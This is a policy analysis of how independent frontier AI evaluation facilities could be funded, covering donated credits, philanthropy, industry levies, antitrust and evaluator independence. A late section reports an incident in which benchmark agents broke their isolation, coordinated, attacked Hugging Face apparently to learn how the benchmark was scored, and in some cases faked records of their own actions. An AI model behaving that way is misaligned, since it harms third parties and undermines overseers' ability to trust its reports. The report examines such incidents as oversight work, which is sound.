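The face value of a credit is the amount of computing or model use it covers multiplied by the donor's list price. A donor can therefore double the face value of its gift by doubling the price, without providing anything more. The gift's actual value to the recipient is what the recipient would otherwise have paid.

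Suppose a fourth founder joins the illustrative facility and offers $20 million in computing credits instead of cash. The founder charges $8.50 an hour for a B200 accelerator, the same as Nebius's on-demand price, so the credits buy about 2.35 million hours. The table shows four ways to value those hours.

| Basis for valuing an hour | Price per hour | Value of the credits |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's list price | $8.50 | $20.0 million |
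| Market rent in January 2026 | About $5.00 | $11.8 million |
| The facility's average cost at 60% use | $3.42 | $8.0 million |
| Electricity alone | $0.21 | $0.5 million |

The last row is roughly the gift's cost to a donor whose chips would otherwise sit idle. When chips are scarce, as they were for much of 2026, the donor could have sold those hours, so its real cost is closer to the market rent.

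The value of donated credits to the recipient depends on what computing hardware it already owns. If the founders have not yet bought their cluster, the credits could let them buy a smaller one. If they already have a cluster running at 60% of capacity, an hour of credit saves them about 21 cents of electricity, unless they need it when the cluster is busy. Even then, the donor's chips are useful only if developers are willing to put their model weights on them.

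A rough formula for the value of a credit to its recipient is

V = F × u × m × [s + (1 − s) × e]

where F is the face value and u is the share that the recipient uses before the credits expire. The cheapest equivalent service costs a fraction m of the donor's list price. Of the credits used, a share s replaces purchases that the recipient had planned to make, and e is the worth of the remaining use as a share of its market price. Take £100 million in credits and assume that u is 50%, m is 70%, s is 20% and e is 25%. The credits are then worth £14 million. If the recipient had planned to buy everything they cover, at the full list price, they would be worth £100 million. The Biosecurity Lab could fall anywhere between these figures. It should at least be able to estimate u and s from its research plan.

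An organisation that only tests models would struggle to use £100 million of model credits. AISI paid about $85 for each simulated network attack by a Claude model, and at that price the credits would buy almost 1.6 million attempts. Credits cannot pay for the engineers' time and laboratory trials that make testing expensive.

The usefulness of credits also depends on the donor's later decisions. If a company raises its price by 50%, the same credits buy a third less. If it excludes its newest model, the recipient can't use the credits for the tests that matter most. Usage caps, which evaluators already complain about, could also prevent the recipient from spending a very large credit in the few days before a release.

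A careful recipient would therefore ask for quantities of computing instead of a sum of money. The contract could promise a number of hours on a named type of chip, or a number of tokens on the best model the donor offers to any customer. It could also guarantee a minimum speed and let unused hours or tokens carry over to the next year. If the donor insists on a sum of money, the recipient could ask for the lowest price that any comparable customer pays.

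How the founders value credits also affects their shares in the facility. If three founders pay $20 million each in cash and the fourth contributes credits with a list price of $20 million, the fourth holds 25% at list price. Valuing the credits at the $8 million they might save reduces that share to about 12%. Under the Charities SORP, their accounting standard, British charities value a donated service at what they would pay on the open market for something equally useful. Founders could write the same rule into their agreement and have an accountant apply it.

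Cash for computing avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 donation in July 2026 for its "compute budget" from Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, can spend such money with whichever supplier is cheapest and switch when prices change.

Cash cannot fully replace credits for testing unreleased models, because an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation even if it can pay for the tokens. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but uses access and tokens that companies provide. This may still create a conflict of interest, since a company can withdraw free access. Founders could accept credits on the same basis, as part of a developer's duty to make its own models available for testing, and leave them out of the budget for building the infrastructure.

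### Philanthropy

Donors can expand an evaluator quickly, as METR's finances show. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint programme of METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR reportedly received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, less than that one grant, perhaps because the donors were to pay it over several years.

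A year later, METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. On 14 August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times that total. These commitments may cover several years, however. If they cover three, they come to about $24 million a year, which is less than twice the 2024 figure.

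The commitments would still be more than enough to build the illustrative facility, but METR intends them for research on subjects such as autonomous capabilities and AI systems that improve themselves. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was short of talent rather than funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. At the time, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. If everyone earned that much, $71 million would cover the annual payroll of $17.6 million for four years.

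The two shortages are hard to separate. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. A shared facility would compete for the same people. Philanthropists who wanted to help it might do more by guaranteeing salaries for five years than by buying accelerators, which a government can buy just as well.

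Donor money has already produced some shared infrastructure. METR says in its report for March to June 2026 that it published Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, for others, including at least one government unit, to use. Grants are a good way to fund such software because nobody can charge for it once it is published.

How much donors control depends mostly on how many of them there are. METR lists a wide range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employ
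ees used to be less strict. Barnes's post said METR was open to their donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of its funding.

METR cannot accept gifts from current employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and this rule may become expensive. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This projection covers all causes and depends on the two companies going public. Much of the new wealth would belong to the companies' employees. Other evaluators will have to decide whether to follow METR's example.

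Stan also points out that a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the money available for examining them. Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The danger is greater for a shared facility than for a single non-profit, because the same fall could lead developers to cancel tests and donate fewer credits just as grants shrink. A founder relying on philanthropy would want the full sum in the bank before construction starts, or at least a pledge that does not depend on a share price.

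Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and it calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising success weakens the claim that philanthropy is insufficient for the best-known evaluators. It does little to show that philanthropy is predictable, because an evaluator that raises a sum in six months may not be able to raise it again in the next six.

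### Funds with several kinds of partner

The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and from four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The announcement gave only the combined total, so outsiders could not tell whether companies or philanthropists had paid most of it. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over its management in 2025, which brought the companies' own industry body closer to decisions about grants.

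AISI's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million pledged by OpenAI. The other partners' shares are less clear. Because a government body leads the project, companies can contribute without choosing which research it funds, an advantage over a fund run by the industry.

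Both funds are too small and too thinly spread to build a facility. The AI Safety Fund's entire opening sum would have paid for a sixth of the illustrative one. They could instead give evaluators money to spend on user fees. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project, which at $3.42 an hour would buy about 390,000 accelerator-hours, or 7% of what the illustrative facility sells in a year at 60% use. Grants from AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund go up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and the largest would buy about 78,000 hours. A dozen £1 million grants, all spent on computing, would keep the cluster busier than most founders could expect in its first year.

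### How few funders there are

These sources overlap more than their variety suggests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it. It traced every evaluation cited in the cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers ran 68% themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly across developers, and developers fund some of the evaluators that assess them.

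The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurred significantly more often than they would have by chance. This agrees with Brundage and colleagues' description of a field with a small number of specialised evaluators and government agencies, and with the individual cases above. Epoch AI, for instance, lists more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025.

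The study is presented as preliminary and covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Because it starts from system cards, it misses outside tests that developers did not cite, so its 68% may overstate the internal share of all testing. Counting evaluations also does not measure spending, since a cheap benchmark run and an eight-week laboratory trial can each appear as one entry. The finding that the same funders recur is therefore firmer than any estimate of how much money each one controls.

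Sharing a funder makes it less likely that any founder loses its funding, but more likely that all of them do. Suppose each of the three founders has a 20% chance of losing its funding before construction starts. If they depend on separate funders and the risks are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one drops out and a 0.8% chance that all three do. If all three depend on the same funder, both chances are 20%, which makes losing all three 25 times as likely.

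The partial shortfall is much easier to survive. With $40 million instead of $60 million, the two remaining founders could still build the secure rooms and buy 600 accelerators, enough for one large pre-release test at a time. The founders should look for funders who would give, and stop giving, for different reasons, and design the facility so that it can open without any one funder.

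## Levies and membership dues paid by AI developers

Under a levy, funding would no longer depend on a few donors choosing to give. Every developer that met a set definition would have to pay an amount determined by a formula. Membership dues work the same way, but they apply only to developers that have agreed to join, and members can resign.

The illustrative facility costs $18 million a year, made up of running costs and a sixth of the building cost. Users could pay for their own electricity and a levy could cover the other $16.2 million. This would avoid leaving chips idle, as charging everyone the average cost would. Suppose, though, that developers have to pay the whole $18 million.

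### Choosing a formula

The simplest levy fixes a rate, such as a small percentage of revenue, and collects whatever that brings in. The facility's costs are mostly fixed, so a fall in developers' revenue would leave it short. The alternative is to fix the budget and divide it. Each developer then pays

B × x ÷ X

where B is the budget, x is the developer's own figure on the chosen base and X is the total for all payers. This always raises $18 million, but each developer's bill now depends on what the others do.

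The choice of base can change a developer's bill many times over. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

| | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $40 billion | $18 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly AI capital spending | $90 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| New models that need testing each year | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Payment if based on revenue** | $12.0 million | $5.4 million | $0.6 million |
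| **Payment if based on capital spending** | $16.2 million | $1.62 million | $0.18 million |
| **Payment if based on number of models** | $8.0 million | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |

The small developer would pay 22 times as much under a charge per model as under a charge on capital spending. The charge per model would take ten times as large a share of its revenue as of the large developer's. The medium developer has almost half the large developer's revenue but only a tenth of its capital spending, because it rents most of its computing. It would therefore lobby for a charge on capital spending, and the large developer would lobby against one.

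*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) argues that members' contributions should rise with the benefit they receive. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges countries by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges members by their share of trade. For a test facility, the closest equivalent to tonnage is the number of models a developer has tested, since each new model takes up rooms, staff and accelerators. But a developer charged this way could cut its bill by releasing fewer, larger updates or by calling a new model a revision of an old one.

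Training compute is harder to relabel, and the Illinois and EU laws already count it. If the three developers used 6, 5 and 1 units of it in a year, they would pay $9 million, $7.5 million and $1.5 million. A developer could still lower its bill by using less compute in training and more when the model answers questions, which can also make the model more capable. Revenue is the easiest base to audit, but the rule would have to define AI revenue, because a company such as Google earns most of its money from other products. A developer that had not yet sold anything would also pay nothing, however dangerous its model.

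Most levies also have an exemption, a floor and a cap. A cap meant to stop one company from dominating the facility can easily give that company a discount. Suppose the facility charges by revenue, exempts developers with less than $500 million (the Illinois threshold), sets a minimum payment of $1 million and caps each payment at half the budget. The large developer's bill falls from $12 million to $9 million and the small one's rises from $0.6 million to $1 million. The medium developer has to pay the remaining $8 million, almost 50% more than before, and its rate is about twice the large developer's.

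The $1 million floor also creates a sharp jump in payments at $500 million in revenue. A developer whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would go from paying nothing to paying $1 million, although its proportional share would be only about $150,000. Charging only on revenue above $500 million, with no floor, would remove the jump at little cost to the budget.

The rules also need to cover missed payments. Curl recommends giving members room to negotiate while keeping the power to penalise them. CERN, the European physics laboratory, temporarily suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis, while the International Telecommunication Union withholds technical assistance from members that do not pay. A test facility could let a struggling developer pay late and withdraw its test slots only if it refused to agree a payment schedule. The facility would need a reserve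 to cover late payments. If the large developer paid three months late, the facility would be short of $3 million, more than a third of its yearly running costs.

### The AI Assessment Fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed the AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Companies would pay a fixed-rate levy, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compare it with the fees that large American companies pay their auditors. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

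At this rate, the levy would raise enough money. One company with $36 billion of capital spending would cover the illustrative facility's entire annual cost, and the three developers in the table would pay a total of $50 million. This estimate may be too high, because the $19 billion to $100 billion range appears to be the companies' total capital spending, and the proposed levy would count only the part spent on general-purpose AI. A cloud company that rents the same chips to banks and film studios would have to decide how much of a new data centre counts as general-purpose AI spending.

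A levy based on capital spending also misses developers that rent computing. If the medium developer rents from a cloud company that does not train frontier models, the spending on that hardware might fall outside the levy. Counting a developer's rental payments as capital spending would solve most of this problem, but it risks charging twice for the same computing when the cloud company is itself a frontier developer.

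The plan relies on companies agreeing to pay, which is the harder problem. For now, a developer that declined would lose only some goodwill. The plan suggests that insurers could eventually give companies a reason to contribute by offering lower premiums to those that undergo credible assessments.

### An opt-in clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. An opt-in fee on the industry would finance the auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so the government can no longer rely on them for neutral technical testing and should instead supervise private organisations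 that do it.

Garcia and Siegel Singh overstate the case for the plan when they write that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies choose. AISI, CAISI and METR are exceptions, but all three depend on developers' cooperation, so the complaint about developers' control over testing is fair.

When a fee is opt-in and the budget is fixed, each departure raises the remaining members' bills and gives them a stronger reason to leave. Suppose the three developers share the $18 million by revenue and the large one leaves. The medium developer's bill triples to $16.2 million and the small one's to $1.8 million. If the medium developer then leaves too, the small one owes the full $18 million, or 0.9% of its revenue.

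One remedy is an assurance contract, an agreement that takes effect only when enough parties have signed. If the signatories had to account for at least 80% of total revenue, the fund could not start without both the large and medium developers, so neither could count on the other to pay for it. The small developer could still stay out, but covering its share would cost the others only $0.6 million. The contract would have to run for several years, because otherwise the same problem would return at the first renewal.

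Membership could also bring a benefit that outsiders do not get. A small example is the legal advantage that California's SB 813 gives audited developers. A developer facing large lawsuits might pay several million dollars for that advantage, but one that expected no lawsuits would still be better off not joining.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

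By early December 2026, no launch had been confirmed, and no published account had named a funder or given a budget. The three companies are the obvious candidates to pay, but a founder should not count on the Authority as a funder or customer until it has a bank account and rules.

The AI companies' model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA bases its members' fees partly on their revenue. The law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong, so the fees are closer to a levy than to voluntary dues. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Without a law requiring membership, the Authority could copy FINRA's fee schedule but could not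 make developers join or stop them from leaving.

The companies also had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or only write standards, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a summary of the reporting in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. The dues would depend largely on that decision. At the illustrative budget's $200,000 per staff member, a standards office with 30 staff would cost $6 million a year. Adding the illustrative facility would raise this to $24 million. The same summary cites people close to the plan who think CAISI may lack the technical capacity and funding to test the most advanced models, which is an argument for having the Authority test them itself.

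### What existing statutes charge

State AI laws have begun to include fees, but these would not pay for a test site. As first introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025) would charge an enrolment fee to auditors rather than developers. The fee could not exceed the reasonable cost of running the register, and the money would go into a fund used only for that purpose. The signed law starts later than the introduced bill would have, so other details may also have changed.

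Such a fee is small in total but can be a heavy burden for small evaluators. If the register cost $1 million a year and 20 auditors shared the cost equally, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a non-profit might have to use money that would otherwise pay part of a researcher's salary.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closer to a levy on developers. It places oversight in a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. The office appears likely to raise money the same way, through assessments on large frontier developers. Any such charge would pay for supervisors rather than accelerators or laboratories. It would still be a useful precedent, because the state would have to decide which developers owe money and how to divide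 the bill.

Curl suggests another statutory route, in which governments would require the roughly 45 companies able to build their own foundation models to undergo audits by an international body. At about $200,000 per company, Curl estimates that the body would earn around $10 million a year. Those figures multiply to $9 million, which is half the illustrative facility's annual cost. With equal fees, a developer with no dangerous models would also pay as much as one with several.

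### Two levies that already work, with difficulty

After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board funds most of its budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve, through a levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value. Companies below a size threshold pay nothing. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the levy funds only the oversight of audits.

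The board's method of enforcing its fee is the part most worth copying. Its rules bar an auditor from signing a clean opinion on a company's accounts if the company is overdue on its share. Listed companies need that opinion, so they have a strong reason to pay and the board does not have to sue for small debts. Illinois could do the same by barring auditors from completing a developer's yearly audit until the developer has paid its levy. The fee formula would be harder to copy because some frontier developers are private companies with no daily market price, and others are divisions of much larger companies.

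Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, the European Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest services and divides it among their providers according to average monthly users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. The problem with this cap is that a provider that makes a loss pays nothing, and Meta complained that this left other companies with a disproportionate share.

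Under the same cap, the levy could collect at most $5 million of the illustrative $18 million budget if the large developer made a profit of $10 billion and the other two made losses. A profit-based cap works for the Commission because several of the platforms it supervises are extremely profitable. AI developers can grow for years without making a profit, so a cap based on revenue would work better for a levy on them.

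Meta and TikTok challenged the supervisory fees they were charged under the EU's Digital Services Act. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions instead of in a general rule, as the Act required. The court did not release either company from the duty to pay, and it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the error. A levy on AI developers would repeat the mistake if the law set fees "in proportion to training compute" but left officials to decide in each bill how to count it. The levy's drafters should publish the counting method before the first bills are sent.

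### When rivals may pool money

A levy agreed among AI developers would be a financial agreement between competitors, which American competition law may forbid. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

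*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes shared computing for safety work among the ways developers could cooperate. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive antitrust law's rule of reason, but that fear of an investigation or lawsuit can deter companies anyway.

Congress has already reduced that fear for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to contracts that carry out a qualifying joint venture. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, and expressly includes setting up and operating facilities. A venture that notifies the government can also limit its liability to actual damages, which competition law normally triples. The illustrative facility appears to fit this description well, provided its founders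 sign a contract, because the guarantee applies only to people making or performing one.

The Act does not protect agreements among members of such a venture on how they market their products or, unless the venture reasonably needs it, exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices. This complicates a levy based on revenue, because the bills can reveal what members earn. If only the large and medium developers belong to the facility, the medium one can calculate the large one's revenue from its own revenue and its share of the bill. With three members, it learns only the combined revenue of the other two, unless the facility publishes every bill. To reduce this risk, an outside accountant could collect the figures and use those from the year before last, or place developers in broad bands. A charge based on the number of models planned for next year would be worse because it could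 reveal release schedules.

Founders should also avoid agreeing on how to recover the cost of the levy. Each developer can decide for itself whether to raise prices. If developers agreed to add a safety surcharge, or promised not to undercut one another so that all could afford testing, courts could treat the agreement as price fixing. Felstead warns that good intentions would not excuse it.

A third risk arises if the members link test results to releases. In one scheme that Felstead examines, developers share an auditor and all pause certain work when any one of their models fails. Courts could see this as an agreement to restrict output, which the research statute does not protect. A shared facility faces less legal risk if it reports each result to the developer concerned and, where the law requires, to a regulator, and leaves the release decision to them.

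Even a careful agreement carries some antitrust uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The old guidelines would have offered limited help to the biggest developers, because their safe zones covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, or research with at least three independent rivals. Founders can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. The department could still sue later, as could state attorneys general and private companies, but requesting the letter costs little compared with the $20 million that each founder would put into the building.

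Outsiders would have a stronger complaint if the facility turned a smaller rival away than if any developer could join by paying dues set by the same formula. Koivula and Tlaie also think that an independent non-profit administrator would ease competition concerns, since the rivals would not run the pool themselves. A compulsory levy would avoid most of these problems. Felstead notes that developers would not break competition law by pausing work if a statute required it, and paying a charge set by statute should be safer still.

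### Taking computing from customers or from research

A levy could also collect computing instead of money, by requiring each developer to set aside some of its own chips for safety research. The developer would then have to cut some other use of those chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models the choice between taking computing from customer services and taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful.

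The model has one developer and one regulator. It covers the 18 months between AI becoming able to automate coding and AI far surpassing top human experts. The developer initially gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total computing doubles every six months. If the developer never changed these shares, the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, would be 75%. Gan takes that figure and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says the results follow from these judgments and are not forecasts.

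At any moment, the risk of catastrophe per month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of each month spent at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each step forward, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

where s is the share of computing that goes to safety. Half of the learning thus happens without any dedicated computing, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

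The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year. The value of computing to customers also grows with the square root of the amount they get. An 11.5% loss of services therefore allows customers' share of computing to fall from 45% to 35.2%, which raises the safety share to 14.8%.

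Gan then asks whether one more unit of safety computing should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from research reduces risk by 25% more, because slower progress leaves more time to build safety knowledge before dangerous capabilities arrive. But it also postpones the end of the period, when the developer no longer needs capability research and can use those chips for something else. If customers can use all the freed chips, the delay deprives them of service, and taking computing from research removes 0.062 units of risk per unit of service lost, compared with 0.084 when it comes from customers. If customers can use none of the freed chips, the figure for research rises to 0.111, which is higher than the figure for customers. The two figures are equal when customers would receive 63.5% of all computing after the period ends.

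Gan also finds that the developer should devote more computing to safety at the start, because safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. Doing this at customers' expense cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Letting the regulator cut capability research too would lower the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

The case for taking computing from customers is weaker than these results suggest, because it depends heavily on the assumption that capability research uses 50% of computing. Gan calculates that the result reverses if research uses more than about 64%, and cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than paying customers. On those figures, taking computing from capability research does less harm, even if customers could use every freed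 chip. Research also becomes the less harmful source as the regulator asks for larger cuts, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

The model leaves out many of the problems a regulator would face. In it, the developer has no interests of its own and obeys every allocation, the regulator can see how the developer uses each chip, and the only effect of rivals is the one-year limit on delay. In practice, a developer would have good reason to relabel capability research as safety research.

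Gan's results apply to large transfers of computing and are of little use in deciding who should pay for a test site. If a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing raised the share devoted to safety from 5% to 14.8%, it would redirect about $980 million a year, more than 50 times the annual cost of the illustrative facility. The three developers would pay for that facility through a levy of 0.03% of their revenue, which is too small to noticeably slow research or reduce customer services.

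## Keeping evaluators independent of those who pay

A levy can stop any one developer from controlling an evaluator's pay, but the developer may still decide who examines its models, what they see and what they publish. A payer can hold four separate powers over an evaluator: choosing it, setting its fee, controlling its access and approving its publications. Most funding reforms affect only the choice of evaluator and the fee.

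### What each power can do

An evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Caroline Siegel Singh, co-author of the clearinghouse proposal, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

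The temptation can be written as a comparison. An evaluator gains by softening a report if

q × V > p × F

where q is how much an honest, unfavourable report raises the chance of losing future work, V is the value of that work, p is the chance that someone catches a softened report and F is the cost of being caught. Suppose one developer's work is worth $5 million to an evaluator over the next five years, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the evaluator $1.5 million on average. If re-checks catch one softened report in five, the penalty has to exceed $7.5 million to outweigh that, which is more than many small evaluators could pay. If someone else chooses the evaluator and q falls to 3 points, a penalty of $750,000 is enough.

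An evaluator that charges developers nothing still relies on them for the access it needs to do its work, and its reputation and grants may depend on that access.

The table shows who usually holds each power.

| Funding design | Chooses the evaluator | Sets the fee | Controls access | Approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays directly | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the contract limits it |
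| Grants pay, evaluator charges nothing | Developer | Donors set the evaluator's budget | Developer | Developer, unless the contract limits it |
| Government institute | Government | Government | Developer, unless a law compels access | Government, within its agreement with the developer |
| Levy pays, developer picks | Developer | Fund | Developer | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Levy pays, fund assigns | Fund | Fund | Developer, unless access is a condition of membership | Depends on the fund's rules |
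| Law sets access and publication, fund assigns | Fund | Fund | Law | Law |

Grants take only the evaluator's fee out of the developer's control. They also give some power to donors, and evaluators often depend on the same few. The AI Assessment Fund would take both the fee and the choice of evaluator out of the developer's control. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But who pays matters little if the developer gives the fund's assessor only three days and a summary document.

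Evaluators can respond to poor access, without needing a law, by assuming the worst about whatever they cannot see. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, explains that ratings marked down in this way are no longer accurate estimates and the developer can dismiss them as uninformed, but that if evaluators make their best guess instead, developers benefit from hiding bad information. Some Google DeepMind staff dismissed the website AI Lab Watch as uninformed when it rated the company poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. A fund could avoid both problems by publishing the evaluator's best estimate alongside a separate grade for access.

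### Investigating OpenAI with OpenAI's credits

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on AI agents that it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently looking mainly for clues about how the benchmark was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract.

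METR took no payment from OpenAI, as is its policy, but the team estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits in six days at OpenAI's offices. METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments the same month, so it could have bought the tokens itself. Paying would have left it almost as dependent on OpenAI, which had to raise the team's usage limits before the team could get through the data quickly.

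OpenAI held the other three powers. It chose to bring in these investigators, and it set the dates they could examine. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones that METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the questions that a regulator would arguably most want answered: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

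OpenAI was more willing to give Wijk and colleagues evidence than to broaden the scope of their work. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The team eventually verified that they had the vast majority of the agents' messages and actions related to the attack.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and the team paraphrased some of the others. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The team also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

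In a footnote, METR's team says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The team stands by its substantive conclusions, and METR deserves credit for the admission, which shows that q × V can influence even an evaluator that charges nothing.

A different concern is that the team used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, and agents running on that model had taken part in ExploitGym. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, and that Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

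The model found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a record of their own actions, but it missed other cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Poor reading ability could explain these misses as easily as dishonesty could. Repeating a sample of the analysis with an unrelated model would help to show which explanation is right, but OpenAI is unlikely to want to send its transcripts to a competitor. A shared facility could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. At the illustrative price of $3.42 per accelerator-hour, $400,000 would pay for about 800 accelerators for the whole six days.

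The free credits do not seem to have changed the findings. The team reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and that some had tampered with their own records, both of which reflect badly on OpenAI. The arrangement did more harm by narrowing the range of questions and making the answers harder for outsiders to check. The choice of model makes the counts less certain but does not show that they are biased in OpenAI's favour.

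### The agreements of October and November 2026

The report came out under better terms than METR had accepted from OpenAI two months earlier. In a note on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic followed within weeks.

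| Agreement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
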